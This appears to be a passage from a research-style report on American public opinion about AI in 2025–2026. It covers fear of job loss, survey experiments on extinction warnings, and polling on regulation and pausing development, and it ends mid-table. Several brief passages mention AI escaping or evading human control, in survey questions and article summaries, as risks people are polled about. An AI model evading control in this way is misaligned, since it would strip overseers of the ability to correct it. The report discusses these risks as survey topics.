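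Change Research's conclusion that "fear-driven narratives are widely accepted" goes further than its results. Voters could have reached the same view by noticing how quickly AI was improving and assuming it would keep improving.

### Anthropic's survey of users and non-users

Anthropic (2026), which has a stake in the results, commissioned the largest survey on the subject. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common of 20 possible fears, with 64% worried about it. It ranked first in every state, with shares ranging from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

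The 64% includes many people who were only mildly worried. Respondents marked each harm that concerned them personally and then rated their worry on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted everyone who chose a point above the lowest. The large sample keeps the national margin of error to 0.6 points, but that margin does not cover any bias from using YouGov's opt-in panel.

Anthropic also reported that 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. It suggested that experience may teach people how to work with AI or show them its limits, and said that other factors probably contributed. The result is favorable to Anthropic, which sells AI to employers, because it implies that workers will worry less once they use the product. Anthropic also published less favorable results, including that only 15% of Americans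 trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

People who dread AI may avoid it, so the 16-point difference does not show that using AI reduces fear. Everyone who uses AI daily at work also has a job, while the non-users include people who are unemployed or retired. Of the 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home, nearly two-thirds described themselves as early to try or adopt new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thought the lower worry in this group probably reflected the outlook of early adopters.

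People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less. Yet Quinnipiac found that 50% of employed graduates used AI at work, compared with 22% of other workers. If using AI were the main influence on worry and reduced it, graduates would be expected to worry less.

An earlier YouGov poll, from March 2024, found the opposite of Anthropic's pattern. Overall, 35% of workers were concerned about losing their jobs or having their hours or pay reduced because of AI. Among the 42% who ever used AI tools at work, 46% were concerned, which implies a figure of about 27% for the rest.

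Both results may be right. YouGov compared workers with other workers, asked about their own livelihoods, and included people who used AI only occasionally. People who write or code for a living are more likely both to use AI and to have reason to fear it. An employer could test how using AI affects worry by giving an AI tool to a random half of its staff and asking everyone about their fears before and a few months after.

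### What had happened to jobs

At the end of 2026, the labor market did not match the forecasts. Unemployment was 4.0% in November. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since 2023, equal to about one in 800 U.S. jobs. Employers' explanations for these layoffs are unreliable, since they can overstate or understate AI's role.

Workers reported more losses than that, but still few. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) described a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults that he commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losses.

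Three percent of employed Americans would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. Goldman's count probably misses some real losses, because small firms and clients of freelancers rarely announce cuts. Reuters interviewed a freelance writer in New Jersey who had lost her work drafting letters to officials and suspected that AI had a role. Like her, workers often have to guess at the cause. In an opt-in survey, a few careless answers can also account for much of a figure as small as 3%. But Dixon's sample left out anyone still unemployed, so it missed the people AI may have hurt most.

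Even at 3%, about ten workers were concerned about their own jobs for each one who reported losing a job to AI, so most of this worry can't come from being laid off. It could still come from seeing others laid off, since each person who loses a job has colleagues, relatives and friends.

The difficulty of finding a new job gave workers a better reason for anxiety, and it could make even those in secure jobs afraid of losing them. Brown and Rothschild (2026) reported in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a month, a level rarely seen since the 1960s. Yet Americans told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in September that if they lost their jobs, they would have only a 46% chance of finding work within three months, near the record low.

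Pew has asked for several years how concerned people are that Americans who want to work can't find jobs, which allows a rough test of whether the best-known warnings raised that concern. The share who were very concerned rose from 31% in January 2024 to 40% that September, months before Amodei's forecast. It went from 41% to 42% between the surveys before and after the forecast, and from 45% to 44% between those before and after the February 2026 essays. Neither warning seems to have made people noticeably more anxious about the job market as a whole. The share reached a record 48% in early October 2026, after the September episode, but hiring was also weak that autumn and the question did not mention AI.

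Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs rose 14 points in Quinnipiac's poll, while general concern about finding work rose only about 4 points over nearly the same period. This suggests that people had grown more pessimistic about AI specifically. News coverage could have caused this, as could improvements in AI itself.

### The shortage of first jobs

Young workers are the main exception to the stability in the labor statistics. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT.

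Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

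Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. Trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet (2026) agreed that young workers in these fields were struggling but called the diagnosis flawed.

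A common alternative explanation is that higher interest rates made companies cut back on hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, a pattern that higher rates would not obviously produce. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, starting in 2022, according to a policy brief by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so a decline that began much earlier would need another cause at first.

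### Whether young people are reacting to their own prospects

The share of people under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a change consistent with their job prospects. The share rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 3 points among those aged 50 to 64 and 5 points among those over 65. If Pew interviewed about 400 people under 30 each time, the margin of error on their 12-point rise would be roughly 7 points, or somewhat more after weighting, so the rise was probably real.

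YouGov also found more worry among young adults in May 2026, when 60% of those under 30 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they or their families relied on, compared with 51% of all adults. But Reuters and Ipsos found that worry about the household varied little by age.

Quinnipiac's results seem to contradict the idea. In Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008), 81% expected fewer job opportunities, the most of any generation. But only 26% of those with jobs were concerned about becoming obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials and 35% of baby boomers. On the face of it, young people believed frightening predictions about the economy but did not apply them to themselves.

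The payroll data suggest a better explanation. Quinnipiac asked only employed people about becoming obsolete, but the trouble for young workers has been getting hired. An unemployed graduate who has sent out 200 applications was not asked. Another who waits tables while looking for a marketing job could truthfully say that AI won't replace waiters. Both might well say, from their own experience, that AI is reducing opportunities. Goldman's count also misses them, because a company that decides not to hire someone has no layoff to announce.

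Headlines remain a possible cause, since young adults hear more about AI than older people do and many of the warnings have been about entry-level work. If young people are responding to their own prospects, those training for exposed occupations such as programming should be much more worried than those going into less exposed ones such as nursing, where employment of people their age has grown. If they are responding to headlines, the two groups should be about equally pessimistic about the country. A pollster could test this by asking people under 30 what work they do or hope to do, with a sample large enough to compare the groups.

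### The missing studies of news and local layoffs

No American study appears to have estimated how much people's fear for jobs increases when they read more about AI or when nearby employers lay off workers. The closest evidence on local layoffs is Anthropic's state figures. Job loss was the leading fear in every state, and most of the 14-point range between Iowa and Mississippi could be chance, because the margins of error for individual states run from 2.6 to 9.1 points. National news reaches every state, so this evenness fits the news explanation better than one based on local layoffs. But layoffs are concentrated in particular cities and companies, so statewide averages would hide their effect.

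Most of the data needed for a better test of whether layoffs raise worry already exist. Federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and states publish the notices. Researchers could match these notices by county to a survey that repeatedly asks the same people the same question, then see whether worry rises more in counties with layoffs than in similar counties without them. If the survey also recorded which news people followed before the layoffs, researchers could check whether those who had read about AI were more likely to blame AI for them.

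## What experiments show about reading a warning

Researchers can randomly choose who reads a warning to tell whether news makes people worry or worried people seek out news. If they split 2,000 people at random, the two halves will be nearly alike in age, politics, use of AI and earlier worry, as well as in traits the researchers didn't measure. One half then reads a warning and the other, the control group, does not. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

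Reading one warning in a survey is still very different from following months of news. Participants read a text they might have scrolled past at home, and they answer questions minutes later, before they can forget it or hear a reply. This probably exaggerates the effect of a single story. But they read it only once and alone, without friends repeating the claim or senators endorsing it, so a cascade cannot start. The control group has also seen years of AI news, so an experiment measures the effect of one more warning rather than the combined effect of all the warnings since 2023.

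### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, an opt-in survey platform, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

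Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with their opening lines. The first group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to human existence, the second's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much impact each would have if it happened.

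The extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three would have looked significant by chance even if none of the hypotheses were true.

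In February, the same headlines raised concern about immediate harms by 0.18 points on the five-point capability scale, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. The best evidence for distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after correction, and it did not recur in June, when a larger sample showed a rise of 0.11 points that could easily have been chance (p = 0.45). The June p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect on what individuals think is therefore unlikely. In every group, people also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered the immediate harms more likely.

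A rating is a weak test of distraction, though, because people can express concern about extinction without giving up concern about fraud. Most critics were thinking of newspapers' limited space and legislators' limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes drew a similarly limited conclusion in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A stricter experiment would give participants a fixed budget to divide among AI's dangers, or let them choose which of several AI stories to read next.

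### Whole articles instead of headlines

Longer texts can change opinions more. In May 2024, American researchers surveyed 3,165 members of an opt-in panel matched to the census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article about its benefits, and others a matching one about its risks. Each article was a little over 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. For example, the positive article predicted personalized teaching, while the negative one warned that students might no longer learn to write. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, 829 had read the positive article, 877 the negative one and 1,330 only the definition.

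Compared with the control group, readers of the negative article rated AI's future effects in those five areas 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale, and readers of the positive article rated them 0.40 points higher. The negative article also had the larger effect on whether people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, lowering that rating by 0.67 points, while the positive article raised it by 0.24. The published text gives the same two figures for support for developing AI further, so one pair may be a copying error.

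The negative article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, much less than it changed beliefs about AI itself. It also raised agreement that scientists should understand every problem that might arise before releasing more AI (by 0.31 points) and lowered confidence that science can solve problems (by 0.22 points). The positive article had no significant effect on any of these three answers.

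The negative article combined many complaints, so nobody can say which of them caused its effect, and extinction was not its main subject. The groups were also less comparable than random assignment alone would have made them, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed hurried participants from the two groups that were given articles but not from the control group, which had no article.

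Bingaman and colleagues had tested a much shorter message in 2021, a single sentence that said AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity" but gave no reason to expect extinction. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among people who read no message.

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation, which Johanna described on the Effective Altruism Forum, used whole articles that did give reasons. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article described only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that described only the dangers raised perceived risk the most, increasing the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9% and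 cutting the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences among them. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Johanna's analysis suggested that readers' belief that regulation would work mattered at least as much as their fear. This finding is less certain than the comparison with the control group, because the experiment did not randomize what people felt or believed after reading. Johanna also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because the experiment used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

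### Asking the same people before and after

Other researchers have asked people for an estimate, shown them a message and then asked for the estimate again. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, did this with real news articles and videos in December 2022. Its 500 American and Dutch participants, recruited through Prolific in ten groups of 50, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. Videos raised estimates by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did.

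The Observatory also asked participants to name the events most likely to end humanity. After seeing the news items, 40% ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. But the Observatory grouped people who ranked AI lower with those who had not changed, so this measure could not show a fall. Even if the news items had only made people's answers vary at random, the result would still have looked like a success.

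In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose most, by 11 points, after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. CNN and CNBC items each raised the average by about 9 points, an *Economist* item and a Fox News video by about 8, and a Fox News article and another *Time* essay by about 4. Concern about the risk rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Increases after all seven items would be unlikely by chance alone, but with 50 people per item, the differences between outlets are much less certain.

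Before seeing any study material, 12.3% of the April participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in December. This comparison is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect of months of real events, though the December group included Dutch participants and the April group did not. The Observatory reported growth of 178%, but the increase was 78%.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a similar test with much smaller effects. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round, 65% kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average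 estimate rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

If those shares describe all 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If each of them had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the direction of the shift is uncertain. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which AI Impacts introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking is unreliable, but the decoy's success suggests that some people were reacting to little more than being asked twice.

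### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes what happened when people heard the case at length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper, so Soares helped measure his own persuasiveness.

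About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely without outside interference. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's summary gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from wide ranges of probability, and the median moved up by only one range. 61% did not change their answer, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

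The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would proceed unimpeded, so this audience's estimate was already ten times as high as the typical researcher's. Its reaction is weak evidence of how people who would never attend would respond. They might have resisted the argument more, or moved further because they started lower.

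Without a control group, the 6-point rise also includes the effect of anything else that happened during the hour. Even in an anonymous poll, some people may have given a higher number because it seemed polite or expected after the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people tended to leave early or ignore the second survey, the matched group would look easier to persuade than the whole audience. Kestin and Soares could have reduced both problems by asking a random half of the audience to answer before the talk and the other half after it.

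People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the arguments, and by 3 among the 32 who had heard "a great deal". Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. One would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since they were new to only some of the audience. But the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the talk, when someone who had just been persuaded might have felt that they had known little before.

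### Why some shifts are large and others tiny

The largest shift relative to the answer scale comes from an experiment about AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text on how AI could save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or nothing. To compare the studies, the table shows each change as a share of the full length of its answer scale. This measure is crude because answers were more spread out on some scales than others.

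| Study | Message | Compared with | Question and scale | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's energy use | No message | AI's effect on the environment, −100 to 100 | −29.4 | 15% |
| Mock-article experiment | Article on AI's risks | Definition of AI | AI's effects in five areas, 1 to 7 | −0.80 | 13% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | Five extinction headlines | No headlines | AI's capability of existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 7% |
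| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | News article or video | Own earlier answer | Chance of extinction, 0 to 100% | +6.8 | 7% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Talk and discussion | Own earlier answer | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, in ranges | +6.4 | 6% |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Own earlier answer | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, 0 to 100% | +1.3 | 1% |

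People who answer a question, read a frightening article and then answer the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and some will give a higher number to be helpful. This is a serious problem for the Observatory's results, but it cannot be the whole explanation for them, because AI Impacts also asked people twice and found almost no change. A control group doesn't fully solve the problem, since people who read only the warning can still guess its purpose.

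The two largest shifts were on questions that closely matched the message. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's energy use lowered people's view of its effect on the environment by 29.4 points on a 200-point scale. On the same scale, it lowered their view of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and on their own lives by 5.7, and it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4. The effect on support for regulation was therefore about a fifth as large as the effect on views of AI's environmental impact. Reading that AI consumes a lot of electricity gives people new information about the environment but not much about extinction or jobs.

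The answer format can also make the same change in opinion look larger or smaller. AI Impacts had people type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range. More people changed their answers with the slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and people offered buttons gave lower estimates before reading any argument. A change in the average also doesn't show how many people changed their answers. The Fox News video in the Observatory's 2023 test raised the mean estimate by about 8 points but the median by much less, so a few people may have raised their estimates a lot. In a pilot study without a control group, Noah Wilson reported that 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned after a three-minute article on superintelligence. That figure is a share of readers, so it can't be compared with a change in an average.

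Counterarguments may matter most. In its first small round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In later rounds without the objections, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the objections, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed, but it is hard to dismiss that three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them when the objections came last. At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, and estimates rose.

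In September 2026, news readers saw Jacob Coxon's warning and President Trump's dismissal of the danger within a week of each other. An experiment that shows people only one side is therefore likely to overstate how much a month of such news affects the average person, even if it correctly measures the effect of Coxon's post on someone who saw nothing else.

### Forecasts of job loss

Researchers have also tested job-loss forecasts. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read a text in which experts predicted that AI would be able to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal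 basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

An earlier deadline did not generally make people more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable than one for 2026. Each group had roughly 600 people, so the three forecasts may have had similar effects, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance. Either way, the result does not support the idea that Dario Amodei's forecast was alarming because its deadline was so close. But Menon and Zhang's participants read forecasts from unnamed experts, over a year before the head of an AI company publicly made such a prediction.

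In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read a statement by a fictitious politician or, in the control group, no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so the experiment measured the effect of a message people had taken in, which readers of a news site often don't do.

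In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, compared with 5.5 points for the balanced one. Adding good news to the warning roughly halved its effect. Because the experiment randomly assigned who saw both sides, it is better evidence on counterarguments than the AI Impacts rounds.

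The statements had much less consistent effects on support for particular policies. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. Simply reading about the subject may have made people more willing to support such policies. Although the statements included a forecast about everyone's jobs, they did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own. This fits the gap in national polls between fear for the country and fear for oneself.

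The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, since those who already expected AI to destroy jobs had little to learn from it. If the same is true of news, a forecast like Amodei's would have changed fewer minds by June 2026, when most Americans already expected AI to destroy jobs, than it would have when fewer people expected this.

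A German experiment used news articles instead of speeches. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly gave 1,150 people a positive or negative article about robots that work alongside factory employees. The articles dealt with job security, safety or workers' autonomy. People who read negative articles judged the robots' risks, benefits and value differently from people who read positive ones. Because everyone read one or the other, the difference could have come from the negative articles, the positive ones or both.

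Campaigners also run tests, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) are mainly about which messages would mobilize people.

### Whether the messenger matters

Commentators thought the warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger spread partly because of who gave them. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people the same extinction or job-loss warning and randomly attributing it to an insider, an academic or a politician. Every statement in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues came from a politician, so it cannot show whether another speaker would have done better.

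The closest test is again the one about the environment. Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed each message to a scientist or a news outlet. The negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The source significantly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI, and that could easily be chance. But the news version reported what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither source had quit a job or had shares to lose.

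The Existential Risk Observatory thought trusted outlets were more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, while 55% to 62% trusted Fox News, whose items raised awareness of AI as a cause of extinction the least. But the outlets had published different stories by different people, so the content could explain the gap as easily as the outlet's name. The comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has the same weakness. AI experts read a randomly assigned text, either a passage by the academic Stuart Russell, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner or computer scientist Bill Joy, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Russell and Aschenbrenner made different arguments in different styles, so a difference in reactions would not show that readers cared who was speaking.

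An appeal to experts can reduce fear. Of the eleven arguments that AI Impacts tested, the one based on expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Their own estimates beforehand had averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so a commenter on the results suggested that the experts' number had pulled them down. By that reasoning, Hubinger's "above 10%" should have reassured many people. If it alarmed them instead, they were probably responding to who he was, his deadline of a decade or the plain statement that AI could kill everyone, rather than to the size of the number.

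Researchers could easily test this by showing different groups Coxon's post under the name of a departing employee, a current employee, a professor or a senator, and showing another group no post. They would need to invent the names, because by late 2026 many participants would recognize Coxon's.

### How long the effect lasts

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. Those who had read the pessimistic statement were no longer detectably more likely than the others to want politicians to intervene, so the effect had either disappeared or shrunk. Assuming people from every group were equally likely to return, the margin of error for comparing the pessimistic and control groups was about 5 points. The follow-up would therefore probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but would have missed one half as large. The American presidential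 election and the collapse of Germany's government fell between the two surveys, and either could have made people forget a short statement about AI.

No one has tested whether a single extinction warning has a lasting effect on people's beliefs. The Existential Risk Observatory noted that in earlier research about half of such effects tended to persist, but it did not contact its own participants again, and the Harvard survey did not follow up with audience members after they left. Studies of a single message also can't show the effect of repeated ones. To measure that, researchers would need to send a random half of a panel an AI story every week for several months, leave the other half to its usual news, and keep surveying both groups after the stories stop.

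## From worry to support for AI policy

Most Americans want stricter control of AI, and most already did before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. How strict they want it to be depends on the choices pollsters give them. In polls from 2025 and 2026, support for halting work on more powerful AI ranged from about a fifth of respondents to nearly two-thirds.

Groups that favor regulation produced some of the most detailed polls, including the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute. Among progressive advocacy groups, Demand Progress (2025) released a poll and Public Citizen (2026) collected other pollsters' findings in a memo. A sponsor can influence results by how it words questions or by publishing only the answers it likes. But Quinnipiac University and Fox News found about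 as much support for regulation as these groups did, so sponsorship does not explain the majorities.

### Regulation and safety testing

In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Respondents may have understood "safety" differently, though. A parent may have thought of chatbots that talk to children, while someone who had just read about Evan Hubinger may have thought of extinction.

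The AI Policy Institute asked a more specific question in June 2026. It had 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels choose between two policies. One would require companies to build in safeguards to stop people from making biological weapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control. The other would impose no such rules and hold users solely responsible for illegal activity. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%.

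Few people were likely to choose no regulation at all, so the institute's questions comparing two forms of oversight are more informative. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When asked about single proposals, 71% supported mandatory testing before release and 59% supported federal testing for national security.

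Its highest figure, 86%, was for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems. Respondents could agree or disagree with a statement about the switch, a format that tends to inflate support because some people agree with almost anything. The statement also didn't mention a cost or explain how the switch would work.

Many people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters in its January 2026 poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reported that confidence was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds of the public had similar doubts in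 May.

These answers make sense if people trust the companies even less, since a voter may expect federal rules to be clumsy and still prefer them to none. In an August 2023 poll cited by Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

More Americans want the federal government than the states to lead on AI regulation, but most would let states regulate it too. In early 2026, 52% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the federal government should take the lead, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would have barred states from regulating AI, while half would have let them do so until Congress acted and another 20% would have let them do so indefinitely.

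The gap between the parties also depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible", and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored the mandatory standards it asked about. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some Republicans who want strict rules may be reluctant to criticize a government led by their own party.

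Still, Republicans' usual resistance to regulation seems weaker for AI. In the Demand Progress poll, 62% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats worried more about too little regulation of AI than about too much. When the group asked about regulation of business in general, respondents split 45% to 44%, with most Democrats and most Republicans on opposite sides.

### Slowing development

Far more Americans favor slowing AI than oppose slowing it, though many take no side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended twelve days after Coxon's post, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options a week later, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News found that most people wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

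In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. These answers don't measure support for a law, since someone can dislike the pace and still oppose limits, perhaps because China might not adopt them.

President Trump argues that a slowdown would help China. Quinnipiac found that 69% considered it important to stay ahead, but Claims Journal observed that the poll did not show how people ranked this against safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before, respondents had to choose, and 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to keep a lead over other countries. Most people who want to stay ahead apparently consider safety more important.

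Pollsters have mostly described the downsides of slowing AI development in general terms. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that in a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed despite mistakes. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, so some supporters of a slowdown might change their minds if a pollster told them it would delay a cancer drug rather than just "breakthroughs."

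According to Draeger, a Politico poll found that 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill. No one appears to have tested whether naming a price similarly changes support for slowing AI.

### A pause or a ban

Support for a halt falls as the alternatives become more attractive. In Politico's September poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development, and 31% wanted to carry on. Landymore reported that 58% of Kamala Harris voters favored a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

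| Poll | Form of the halt | Alternative offered | Support for the halt |
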